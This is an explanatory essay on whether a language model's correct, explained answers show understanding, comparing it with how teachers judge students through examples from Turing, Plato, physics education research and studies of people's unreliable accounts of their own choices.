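# Does explaining an answer show that a language model understands it? The comparison with testing a student

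## What is the argument from the student to the language model?

A language model is a computer program that its developers train to predict text and then, usually, train further by reward so that it gives useful answers. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. If a user asks one of them why the Moon has phases, it will very likely give the right answer and the reasons for it. When a student answers this way, teachers conclude that the student understands why the Moon has phases. Some people draw the same conclusion about the model. Others think the comparison is misleading, partly because nobody can explain in much detail how a model produces its answers.

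The reasoning that carries the verdict from the student to the machine can go by the name of the student argument:

1. When a student answers a question correctly and says why the answer is correct, teachers judge that the student understands.
2. A language model answers questions correctly and says why the answers are correct.
3. Like evidence deserves like verdicts.
4. So the language model understands.

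Premise 2 can be checked by observation, and it is true over a wide range of subjects. Premise 1 describes a habit of teachers, and the argument works only if that habit is sound. Most of the dispute concerns premise 3, because two pieces of evidence can look alike but differ in how strongly they support a conclusion. A perfect score on a spelling test is good evidence that a child can spell the words if the book was closed, but very weak evidence if the child had the word list on the desk. So someone can accept that a model's explanation is as good as a student's, word for word, and still deny that it is equally strong evidence of understanding.

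An oral examination gives teachers some evidence that a student understands, and they do not expect the certainty of a mathematical proof. The question is how much a good explanation should raise our confidence that its author understands, and whether it should do so as much for a model as for a student.

### How a language model learns to answer and explain

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes how a language model is trained in *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review. The model receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", words like "deserved" and "expected" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate training program compares the prediction with the actual next word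 and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its simulated neurons affect one another, so that the actual word becomes more probable. This cycle repeats over web pages, books, video transcripts and whatever other text the developers can get. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had about 175 billion weights, and Mitchell thinks the company's later models probably have many more.

Training a model to predict text is not enough to make it a helpful chatbot, so developers also train it on conversation and on following instructions. They hire people to pick the best of several responses and use those choices to guide further training.

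Language models learn from books and web pages, which very often give an answer together with the reasons for it, so a model can learn the reasons in the same way it learns the answers. But the steps the model itself takes from a question to an answer are somewhere in its weights, and no programmer wrote them down.

Many current models also write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. It might contain the lines of a calculation, for example. The model takes this text as input when it produces the answer, so the text can affect the answer. An explanation that a user asks for afterwards can't affect the answer already given.

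### Understanding, knowing facts and being conscious

What teachers hope to find in an examination is a grasp of how the facts of a subject depend on one another, which lets whoever has it handle new and altered cases. That is the sense of "understanding" at issue here, though philosophers have more refined accounts. A pupil may know, as separate facts, that the Moon circles the Earth, that the Sun lights half of it, and that a new moon comes round about every 29 and a half days. A pupil who understands the phases can also work out what an astronaut on the near side of the Moon would see of the Earth at new moon. (A full Earth.)

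Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe human understanding in similar terms, as building highly compressed models of what causes what. Their example is the move from Ptolemy's epicycles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's explanation of planetary motion by gravity. They contrast such models with a vast statistical record of which words go together. On the view they report, causal understanding may bring the ability to learn a concept from a few examples, apply it to new situations, reason about what would have happened if things had been different, and explain one's reasoning.

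Explaining is only one item on that list. A teacher who hears a good explanation infers the other items. This often works with people, because someone who is skilled at one thing tends to be skilled at similar things. Mitchell writes in The Yale Review that the same is not true of AI systems, whose abilities she calls "jagged".

This definition of understanding does not include consciousness, so someone who is sure that no language model feels anything can still ask whether one could correctly answer questions about the view from the Moon.

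### Turing's oral examination

The argument is older than language models. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the player politely declines, claiming it could never write poetry.

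Turing considered an objection from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing called this the argument from consciousness. He replied that the imitation game without the human player is a viva voce, an oral examination that tests whether a candidate really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

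Turing then imagined such an oral examination. The candidate has written a sonnet that opens by comparing someone to a summer's day, and the examiner asks whether a spring day would do as well. The candidate replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests a winter's day, which would scan, but the candidate says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then argues that Mr Pickwick, Dickens's genial hero, reminds one of Christmas, that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Pickwick would surely not mind the comparison. The candidate answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, and Christmas is special.

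Each of these questions changes the case slightly. A candidate who had memorised a commentary on the poem probably wouldn't find a reply about Pickwick in it. Turing's examination therefore requires more than premise 2 does, and answering such questions well is stronger evidence of understanding than giving one polished explanation of a point that hundreds of textbooks explain.

Turing did not know whether Jefferson would still dismiss the answers as artificial signalling. He thought only that Jefferson could no longer call the machine "an easy contrivance", a phrase Turing took to cover devices such as a recording of someone reading a sonnet. A critic who still held out would have to explain why he accepts that other people think, since nobody else can feel their thinking either. This is premise 3 in the form of a demand for consistency. Turing was also willing to consider machines whose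 builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked. Philosophers such as John Searle and Ned Block later objected that the process matters, and imagined systems that pass the examination by what they took to be the wrong kind of process.

### A defender and a critic in 2026

In 1950 no machine could take such an exam. Turing expected that by the end of the century people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, but he was wrong. In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, cited by Mitchell and Krakauer, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could someday understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed.

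In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, the writer Andy Masley (2026) suspects that serious people in 1960 would have said at once that a current model could think if they had been given one to play with. His first claim is that human thinking and understanding mostly do not depend on consciousness. Where they do, he means consciousness in the sense of information being available to many parts of a system at once, which he says current models can replicate, rather than felt experience. His second claim is that current models seem to have the qualities that are necessary and sufficient for real understanding. He does not say that they can do all the thinking that people do, and he points out that he can think even though he cannot think as Einstein could.

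Masley compares "understand" with "lift" and "compute". Only people and animals lifted things before there were machines to do it, but nobody now minds saying that a forklift lifts. "Computer" was once a job title. He argues that human-sounding words do harm when they suggest abilities a machine lacks, but that it is also harmful to refuse to use them when the machine has those abilities. He blames much of the resistance to using these words for machines on a popular picture of the mind that he calls folk Cartesianism. *AI and Folk Cartesianism* describes one part of this picture as a unified self that floats above the mental processes and observes them. Someone who gives up that picture has less reason to think that understanding requires an inner observer.

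Masley reaches the same conclusion as the student argument, but by different reasoning. He starts from what understanding consists of, so his case could hold even if explanations turned out to be poor evidence of understanding. His forklift comparison supports that case only in part, because anyone can see a forklift raise a pallet, while the two sides dispute whether a model has grasped how the facts of a subject fit together.

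Mitchell argues the critic's side in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (August 2026), a conversation with the mathematician Steven Strogatz. Strogatz brought up students who get the right answers for the wrong reasons. Mitchell calls this performance without competence. The student has memorised a textbook problem and its solution but can't solve a slightly different version. When asked what would count as evidence that an AI system understands, she named no single test. A philosopher visiting her institute had distinguished 25 types of understanding, and she doubts that there is a single notion of real understanding. She prefers to look at several dimensions. She says a model will write a coherent short story and then often fail in weird ways when asked questions about it.

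Mitchell does not deny that the models can do remarkable things. When Strogatz mentioned the unit distance problem, a long-standing question from Paul Erdős that an AI system had recently solved by joining two parts of mathematics, she was willing to call such a combination creative. She disputes premise 3. In *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (2023), she pointed out that examiners assume a human candidate cannot have memorised vast amounts of text related to the questions, and that a candidate who answers correctly can apply the same understanding to new situations. She argued that neither assumption was yet appropriate for AI systems, and in 2026 she still warns that tests designed for people make the first one.

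Masley and Mitchell agree more than their conclusions suggest. Masley thinks that when people deny that AI thinks, they are chiefly denying that it could follow a line of reasoning through to a case it has not seen before. Mitchell's memorising student fails on just such a case. Both treat new cases as the test, so experiments could address much of their disagreement.

### Three conclusions that an explanation might support

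A good explanation might show that it is correct, that the speaker understands the subject, or that it describes how the speaker reached the answer. These are easy to confuse, but an ordinary breakdown is enough to show that they are different.

Suppose a car will not start because an interior light stayed on all night and drained the battery. Three people look at the car and correctly say that the battery is flat. Each also explains why it is flat and how they could tell.

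A neighbour says that a car won't start because a light must have stayed on and drained the battery, and cites the dim dashboard as evidence. The explanation is correct. But the neighbour is repeating a phrase heard from someone else, doesn't know whether a long drive would help, and would have said the same about any car that wouldn't start, without looking at the dashboard.

Suppose a mechanic blames a car's alternator, the part that recharges the battery while the engine runs, and cites the dashboard as evidence. The alternator is fine, and the mechanic suspected it because of two flat batteries earlier that morning, not because of the dashboard. The mechanic still understands cars, and would find the mistake after a minute with a voltmeter.

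A child says that the car battery is flat because her father washed the car yesterday. She says she thought of this because the battery also went flat the last time he washed the car. Washing did not drain the battery, and she does not know what a battery is for, but she has told the truth about how she came to her answer.

When the three talk about the light, the alternator and the washing, they give subject explanations, which are accounts of why the answer is true. When they say how they could tell, they give self-explanations, which are faithful if they match what actually produced the answer. Only the child's self-explanation is faithful. In the student argument, correct subject explanations are the evidence for understanding. None of the argument's premises is about faithfulness, though a fluent explanation easily gives the impression that the speaker is recounting how they reached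 the answer.

Experiments on models show similar gaps. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the write-up of a 2025 NeurIPS keynote, Mitchell describes giving coloured-grid puzzles to people and to models, including OpenAI's o3. The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule, applies it to a new grid and states the rule in words. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for models, which received the colours as numbers. In one case o3 stated a rule that did not fit the examples but happened to give the right grid. When shown the puzzles as images, models sometimes stated the intended rule but drew the wrong grid, for instance because they had misjudged its dimensions.

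The stated rule almost always matched the grid the model had produced, whether the rule was right or wrong. Mitchell takes this as evidence that the rules were faithful. It is some evidence, but a rule the model fitted to its grid afterwards would match just as well.

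## Why does an explained answer count as evidence that a student understands?

### Plato on giving an account

The question of what a reason adds to a correct answer is at least as old as Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates compares two guides to the town of Larisa. One has walked the road before, while the other has never been there but has a true opinion about which road it is. Either guide will get a traveller to Larisa, so Meno wonders why anyone should value knowledge more than true opinion.

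Socrates answers by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose works could supposedly move and would run away unless their owners tied them up. True opinions also run away, he says, until their owner ties them down with "causal reasoning", in W.R.M. Lamb's 1924 translation. A more recent version in Haslanger's *Text Analysis Presentation*, a handout for an MIT philosophy course, has "an account of the reason why". An opinion tied down this way becomes knowledge and stays. The guide who only has an opinion may well give it up if a stranger insists that Larisa lies the other way.

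Socrates says this tying down is the "recollection" he described earlier, when he questioned an uneducated slave boy about how to draw a square with twice the area of a given one. The boy found the answer, but Socrates thought his new opinions were still like a dream. They would become knowledge if someone asked him the same things many times and in different ways.

The points so far concern what an account does for the person who has it. A teacher hears only the words, and needs to know whether someone could produce them without the knowledge. Plato came closer to that problem in the *Theaetetus*, written in about 369 BC according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus*. Socrates points out that jurors relying on hearsay can reach the right verdict about something only an eyewitness could know, which gives them a true opinion without knowledge.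 So Theaetetus, a young mathematician, suggests that knowledge is true opinion together with an account, and Socrates considers three meanings of "account".

If an account is just a thought put into words, then everyone with a true opinion would have knowledge, since anyone who can speak can do that sooner or later. If it is instead a list of a thing's parts in order, a person could give one and still lack knowledge. Socrates gives the example of a pupil learning to write, who spells "Theaetetus" correctly, starting with TH and E, but starts "Theodorus" with T and E, even though the first syllable is the same. The pupil had a true opinion about how to spell the first name and could go through its letters, but he did not know the syllable.

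An account might instead state what distinguishes a thing from everything else, such as that the sun is the brightest of the heavenly bodies. Socrates objects that nobody can have an opinion about Theaetetus in particular without already having some idea of what sets him apart, such as his snub nose. If the account has to be *knowledge* of the difference, the definition of knowledge is circular. Socrates and Theaetetus end their discussion without a definition.

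Plato's word in these passages is *epistēmē*, which translators usually render as "knowledge", though some scholars think "understanding" is closer. The writing pupil is the most useful of these examples for a teacher, because his account of the first name is correct and his mistake shows only when he writes a second one.

### What someone who understands can do

In *Understanding Why* (2016), the philosopher Alison Hills says that someone who understands why a fact is true believes both the fact and the correct reason for it, and also has six abilities, at least to some degree. Suppose a teacher asks whether London is colder in January or July, and why. A student correctly answers that January is colder because the northern hemisphere leans away from the Sun then, so sunlight arrives at a lower angle and for fewer hours a day.

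| Ability | In the example | Does the student's answer show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why p | Follow a teacher's account of the tilt | No |
| Explain why p in one's own words | Say how the tilt makes January cold | Yes, if the words are the student's own |
| Conclude from q that p | Work out from the tilt alone which month will be colder | Not directly |
| Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason | Work out that Sydney will be colder in July | No |
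| Give q as the reason when told that p | Pick out the tilt as the reason | Yes |
| Give the right reason for a similar fact | Explain why Sydney is colder in July | No |

So an explained answer shows at most two of the six abilities, and even those two are doubtful if the student is repeating someone. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, retells a standard philosophical example of a child who has heard that faulty wiring caused a house fire. The child can correctly say that the house burned down because of the wiring, but cannot explain how faulty wiring starts a fire. Philosophers use such cases to distinguish knowing why something happened from understanding why it happened.

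Hills's list has critics. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, reports considerable agreement among epistemologists that constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions are part of understanding why something is so. She denies that this makes understanding a kind of practical know-how, and thinks people use the same abilities in ordinary knowledge of facts. Sliwa, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, objects that such a list is too narrow for morality because it leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. A teacher asking about the seasons doesn't need to settle either dispute.

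People also disagree about whether such abilities constitute understanding or are only signs of it. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, illustrates the disagreement with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP finds the distance in a table of past observations and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION calculates the distance from Newton's laws as d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. It gets only 76% right because the formula ignores air resistance. Someone who thinks the score constitutes understanding will say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better, but someone who treats the score as indirect evidence can prefer EQUATION because it represents how distance depends on time.

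In an oral examination, an explanation is evidence of understanding whether understanding is something inside the student or consists entirely of abilities like those Hills describes. If it consists of abilities, one explanation shows only a few of them, but it is evidence that the student has the rest.

### Why people ask for the principle

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, ask why people care what a student or a doctor understands, and not just how often they are right. They propose that people use the concept of understanding as a proxy for robust competence, meaning a stable and flexible ability to succeed at a task in many different situations. People rely on one another's work, so they need to decide whom to trust and learn from. But a patient sees a doctor handle a few cases at most, probably routine ones, and even a long record of routine successes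 may be weak evidence of how the doctor would handle an unusual case.

Asking a doctor for the principle behind a treatment, or what would happen if the patient also had a weak heart, is much easier than checking the doctor's track record. Queloz and Beckmann think it is also more reliable, because two people with the same record can differ in how they would deal with something new. A teacher who decides that a student has understood a principle, and not merely got the answer, is predicting that the student could solve a range of other problems.

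This proposal treats understanding as one of several sources of robust competence. Achilles was formidable in all sorts of battles mainly because of his strength and reflexes. A mechanic can deal with an unfamiliar fault because he has a mental model of the engine, an internal representation that preserves how its parts depend on one another. He knows that the radiator cools the fluid, that the fluid has to circulate, and that a faulty thermostat can stop it. Asking for an explanation is therefore a sensible way to choose a mechanic but a poor way to choose a warrior.

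The method would also work poorly with mechanics if people who understood engines could rarely explain what they understood. Queloz and Beckmann therefore ask why human understanding so often takes a form that people can put into words. A useful mental model has to predict what will happen and be small enough for a person to remember and think with. They argue that social life pushes people further towards simplicity. An expert who wants others' trust has to show competence in a short conversation, and a teacher has to pass that competence on by talking. A few general principles suit both purposes better than many exceptions.

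They express the trade-off as a sum that learners try to make small:

L(D | M) + λL(M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the mental model M. L(D | M) is the number of bits needed to describe future observations D to someone who already has the model, and it is small when the model predicts well. The weight λ sets how much simplicity counts. Kepler's three laws are much shorter than Tycho Brahe's catalogue of planetary positions, which predicted little, and an astronomer can use them to work out where Venus will be next month. People have to remember, show and teach what they know, and each of these demands adds to the weight on simplicity. A learner without them could end up with a huge model that predicts very well but that nobody can put into words. Queloz and Beckmann call this opaque understanding, and think many deep learning systems have it.

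The philosopher Michael Hannon thinks the point of the concept of understanding is to identify good explainers. On his view, someone who explains well has already shown most of what people want to know when they ask who understands. Queloz and Beckmann instead think good explaining matters mainly because it tends to come with competence, so it loses much of its value when someone can explain well without being competent.

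Their account of where the concept came from is a hypothesis, and they support it mostly by showing how well it fits the way people talk about understanding. But premise 1 of the student argument, that teachers are right to credit a student who explains a correct answer, depends only on the weaker claim that good explanations and robust competence usually go together in people. Queloz and Beckmann also limit their claim to people, saying that the signs of understanding work because it is difficult, "at least for human agents", to keep producing them without the mental model. They accept, too, that people can understand something without being able to explain it well. A chess grandmaster may see what a position requires and be unable to say how, and plenty of people who understand their subject lecture on it badly.

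### When people say that someone understands

In *Depth and deference*, Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo (2016) ran four experiments on when people say that someone understands something and when they say only that the person knows it. When someone had very little explanatory information, participants were more reluctant to say that the person understood something than that the person knew it. This tendency was associated with participants' willingness to defer to the person as a possible expert. The researchers concluded that people use the word "understand" partly to identify experts worth listening to on the wider subject.

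That fits the proxy proposal well, though a correlation with deference cannot establish what a concept is for. The experiments support the description of the habit in premise 1, but they do not show how reliable the habit is, because they do not show whether the people whom participants credited with understanding would have coped with new problems.

In a follow-up, *Folk Attributions of Understanding*, Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo looked at beliefs that are true by luck, as when someone reads the right time from a stopped watch. Philosophers usually think that such luck rules out knowledge, but some have argued that a person can still have understanding. Luck made little difference to whether participants attributed knowledge or understanding. So people may attend more to how much someone can explain than to how that person came by the explanation. A teacher sometimes has to consider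 how a student came by an explanation, because the student may have memorized it.

### How far a good explanation should raise a teacher's confidence

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on a comparison. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the student understands than if the student does not:

likelihood ratio = P(good explained answer | understands) ÷ P(good explained answer | does not understand)

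The following numbers are invented. Before the examination, a teacher thinks there is a 0.5 probability that a student understands the seasons. If the student understands, the chance of a correct answer with a good explanation is 0.9 rather than 1, because some students who understand are nervous or inarticulate. If the student does not understand, the chance is 0.05. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18.

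If 100 of 200 such students understand, about 90 of those 100 will explain the answer well, and so will about 5 of the other 100. About 90 of the 95 good explanations will then come from students who understand. A good explanation therefore raises the teacher's confidence that a student understands from 0.5 to 90 ÷ 95, or about 0.95.

The same result follows from the general rule that the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Here the likelihood ratio is 18, so odds of 1 to 1 become 18 to 1. If only one student in ten had understood, odds of 1 to 9 would have become 2 to 1, a probability of only about 0.67. A teacher therefore has more reason to follow a good explanation with a second question when few students in the class understand.

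The ratio is much more sensitive to the 0.05 than to the 0.9. If every student who understood explained perfectly, it would rise only from 18 to 20. If students who did not understand explained well 10% of the time instead of 5%, it would fall to 9. So the strength of a good explanation as evidence depends mostly on how often people explain well without understanding.

The teacher also has to decide beforehand what counts as understanding. Wei gives the example of a child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round it. A schoolteacher may credit the child with understanding why the Earth orbits the Sun, but a student in a university seminar would have to say more. The child's sentence can therefore be strong evidence of understanding at school level but almost no evidence of the understanding expected of a physicist.

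### Why students seldom explain well without understanding

The teacher can't tell from the student's words that the chance is 0.05 and not 0.5. Teachers rely on background facts about students for that, usually without thinking about it.

A student can remember only so much. A school astronomy course might raise several hundred "why" questions, and learning a separate answer to each would take more work than learning the few principles from which the answers follow. A student who relies on memory alone will probably face a question they can't answer.

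Most students have also seen few ready-made explanations, perhaps only those in one textbook, one teacher's lessons and some notes, and the examiner often knows what these contain. If the book explains winter in London, the examiner can ask about winter in Sydney, and a good answer is then unlikely to be a quotation.

When students misunderstand something, their errors tend to follow known patterns. For example, many people believe that winter comes when the Earth is farthest from the Sun, though the Earth is closest in early January. A student who believes this will usually say so when asked what causes winter. If not, the question about Sydney should expose the mistake, because distance from the Sun cannot make one hemisphere cold while the other is warm. A few well-chosen questions can catch most misunderstandings if there are only a few common ones. Researchers have since based a formal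 framework for testing language models on this assumption.

Queloz and Beckmann also discuss patterns of error, but they treat a pattern as a mark of understanding and expect a person without understanding to fail erratically. The student with the distance theory shows how both views can be true. This student has a mental model that yields some correct predictions about London, but the model is wrong, and its errors are regular enough for a teacher to look for them.

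Finally, the examiner has the same kind of mind as the student and once learned the same subject, so what the examiner found difficult is a fair guide to what the student finds difficult. A teacher who hears a student explain how the angle of sunlight affects temperature doesn't usually check whether the student knows that the Sun is hot. Teachers have also seen how earlier students who explained things well did in later work, so their trust in a good explanation rests partly on experience.

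Some students pass the test without understanding, but as long as these facts hold, they are a small minority of those who explain well.

### What the explanation adds to the answer

In the invented example, the answer and explanation together had a likelihood ratio of 18. To separate their contributions, suppose the teacher first asks only whether London is colder in January or July. Every student who understands answers correctly, and so do half of those who don't, even if only by guessing. The correct answer alone therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, which raises the teacher's confidence that the student understands from 0.5 to about 0.67.

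Then the teacher asks why. Among students who have given the right answer, 90% of those who understand can explain it well, compared with 10% of those who do not. The explanation has a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, and 2 × 9 gives the 18 from before. The explanation is stronger evidence than the answer because it is much harder to get right by luck. A student guessing the month has only two to choose from, but a good explanation has to mention the tilt, connect it with the angle of the sunlight and the length of the day, and say correctly which hemisphere leans toward the sun.

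The explanation adds evidence only if a student could have got the answer right and still explained it badly. Suppose the students who don't understand have learned from revision cards that give each answer with the reason underneath. Those who remember the answer also remember the reason, so they give a good explanation 90% of the time, just like the students who understand. The ratio for the explanation is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, and counting it as further evidence would count the same memorization twice. The teacher's confidence should stay at 0.67, where the answer alone had left it, however polished the explanation is.

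The teacher can still check whether the student understands by asking a question that is not on the card, such as what the seasons would be like on a planet whose axis did not tilt.

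## When does the test give the wrong verdict on students?

### Benny's decimal point

Besides memorising revision cards, a pupil can give correct answers without understanding them by following a false rule that often gives the right result. *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes Benny, a twelve-year-old whose teacher thought he was one of her best pupils in mathematics. His class used Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), in which children worked through printed exercises alone and took a test on each skill. An aide marked the tests from an answer key, and pupils needed at least 80% to pass. Benny got through the tests faster than most of his classmates.

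In an interview, Benny correctly multiplied 0.7 by 0.5 to get 0.35. He multiplied 7 by 5 to get 35, then put two digits after the decimal point because each number in the question had one. But he used the same rule to add decimals. To add 0.3 and 0.4, he added 3 and 4 to get 7, counted two decimal places, and answered 0.07 instead of 0.7.

Another of his rules was to turn fractions into decimals by adding the top number to the bottom one, so 2/10 became 1.2, and both 4/11 and 11/4 became 1.5. It didn't bother him that different fractions came out the same. When the aide marked an answer wrong, Benny often assumed that he had written a correct answer in a form the key did not list, and he changed it to fit the key's pattern. He agreed with Erlwanger that this was like a game, and called it "a wild goose chase".

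A teacher who asked Benny why 0.7 × 0.5 is 0.35 would have heard a good explanation, because his counting rule is the one schools teach for multiplication. The question about addition revealed his error, and his explanation of 0.07 showed that it came from a method he used consistently and readily defended, not from a slip. Erlwanger visited him twice a week for eight weeks and spent part of that time on remedial lessons, but five weeks later Benny still answered 0.07. He had begun to have doubts, though. He had measured himself at 157.5 cm and a friend at 145.5 cm, and he knew that the total was 303.0 cm, while his rule gave 30.30.

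### Physics students who can do the calculations

Students can recite a law of physics and calculate with it without believing it. In 1990 Eric Mazur, a physicist at Harvard, read that after a few months of physics, students could recite Newton's third law, which says that two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other. Most could also use it in calculations, yet many firmly believed that when a heavy truck hits a light car, the truck exerts the larger force. In *Confessions of a converted lecturer*, Mazur (2007) recalls thinking that this could not be true of his own students. He gave them the test used to show this, and one student asked whether to answer as he had taught them or according to how they really thought.

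Mazur then began to put two questions about the same topic in one examination. Mazur (1997), in *Peer Instruction*, gives an example about electric circuits. In the conventional question, students had to set up and solve two equations to find a current and a voltage. The conceptual question needed no calculation. It showed three identical light bulbs in a row, connected to a battery, with a switch that opened a path around the third bulb. Students had to say what would happen to the bulbs and the current when someone closed the switch. (The third bulb goes out, and the other two get brighter because the battery now has to drive current through only two bulbs.)

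Most physicists would consider the conceptual question about the bulbs easier than the calculation, but students averaged 4.9 out of 10 on it and 6.9 on the calculation. About 39% did substantially worse on the conceptual question, and only 9% did substantially worse on the calculation. Some students got full marks for the calculation and none for the conceptual question. More than 40% thought that closing the switch would not change the current from the battery, and many of them still solved the equations. If students who misunderstand circuits can often solve the standard problem, a correct solution is only weak evidence of understanding, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1, however long the calculation is.

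The best-known test of this kind is the multiple-choice test in *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992). It was designed to make students choose between Newton's ideas and common-sense alternatives, such as the idea that a moving object must have a force pushing it along. Professors tended to find the questions trivial until they saw how their own students did. Among 612 students in regular high-school physics classes in Arizona, the average score rose from 27% before the course to 48% after it. Guessing would give 20%, and the designers regard 80% as the threshold for thinking in Newtonian terms.

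Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, collected results from 62 courses with 6,542 students, nearly all of them on this test and the rest on its predecessor. To compare classes that started at different levels, he calculated how much of the possible improvement each class had made:

gain = (score after − score before) ÷ (100 − score before)

One class at Arizona State University, for example, went from 52% to 63%, gaining 11 of a possible 48 points, or 0.23. The 14 traditional courses in Hake's survey, which relied on lectures and standard problems, also averaged 0.23. The 48 courses in which students discussed the ideas and got immediate feedback averaged 0.48. Hake got his data by asking colleagues for it, which he thought favoured successful courses, so typical gains may have been lower.

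### How the mistakes came to light

Asking Benny for his reasons exposed his misunderstanding. The physics tests use a related method, although they do not ask students to explain anything. Hake notes that the wrong options on the Force Concept Inventory came from interviews in which students said how they thought about motion, which makes those options tempting. Once researchers knew the common mistakes, they could detect them with a multiple-choice question.

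Interviews also show why follow-up questions matter. Hestenes and colleagues asked 16 graduate students about buoyancy and judged that only two really understood it. A third of the others could state Archimedes' principle, which says that the upward force on an object equals the weight of the fluid it displaces. But they did not know that this force exists because pressure increases with depth, and some offered peculiar theories instead. A teacher who asked why a ship floats and accepted Archimedes' principle without asking anything further would have passed these students.

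### People who overrate how well they can explain

In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood how devices such as a zipper, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock work. Participants then wrote the fullest step-by-step explanation they could of some of these devices and rated their understanding again. Next they answered a question that requires a grasp of the mechanism, such as how someone could pick the lock, and gave another rating.

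In a study by Rozenblit and Keil, participants rated their understanding of devices lower after trying to explain them, and many were surprised by how little they knew. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it was much weaker for other kinds of knowledge, such as the capitals of countries, the plots of films or how to bake cookies. The researchers suggested that people can work out a good deal about a device while looking at it, and mistake this for knowledge they remember. People also seldom have to explain how a device such as a zipper works, so they seldom find out that they can't.

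*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a philosophical paper, uses Keil's experiments to separate understanding from the sense of understanding, and suggests that scientists too may think they understand more than they do. Students' own opinions of how well they understand are therefore poor evidence for a teacher. But the experiments support testing students by asking them to explain, because trying to explain corrected the participants' opinions of their own understanding.

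### False accounts of one's own choices

People are much less reliable when they explain their own thinking. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and virtually everyone said no when asked directly whether it could have mattered.

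Nisbett and Wilson think that people answer such questions by judging what would be a plausible reason, not by looking back at what happened in their minds. The knit of a stocking is a plausible reason for liking it. In another experiment, participants read a file about a woman applying for a job as a counsellor. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated the woman and said how each detail had affected their ratings. People who had not seen the file guessed what effect such details would have.

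The participants' accounts closely matched the outsiders' guesses. Both groups were right about which details affected judgments of her intelligence, and what they said correlated with the real effects at 0.94 and 0.98 (1 would be a perfect match). When the participants said what had made them like her, the correlation was −0.31, and the outsiders did about as badly. If people could observe their own thinking, the participants should have done better than the outsiders.

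Nisbett and Wilson admit that some participants in the stocking experiment may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Critics also objected to some of the statistics, and their reanalysis of the job applicant experiment found clear signs that participants had some access to their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson also accept that some self-explanations are accurate. They expect a car mechanic to be fairly accurate about how he decides between an ignition fault and a carburettor fault, because he learned explicit rules for it, but they think he would be reporting those rules rather than observing himself use them. The same largely applies to a student who solves equations by a method learned in class.

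The stocking study also shows only what influenced shoppers on average, so any one shopper might have been right about her own choice. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect errors by individuals. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed people the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. Three times in each series of 15 pairs, he used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected.

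Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% when the researchers included swaps that people mentioned afterwards. In the other cases, they usually explained a choice they had not made, and independent raters found these explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some participants cited features that only the wrong photograph had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that fitted only the original choice, so they had retained some trace of it.

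Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found the same effect with jam and tea. Consumers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the researchers replaced cinnamon-apple jam with bitter grapefruit. So a person can sincerely give specific reasons that cannot have produced the choice. How often this happens outside such experiments is less clear, because people's choices are rarely secretly swapped in ordinary life.

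### Understanding that people cannot put into words

A teacher can also make the opposite mistake and fail a student who understands something but can't explain it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face in a crowd without being able to say how. Cyclists keep their balance by steering in the direction they are falling, but few could tell a beginner this.

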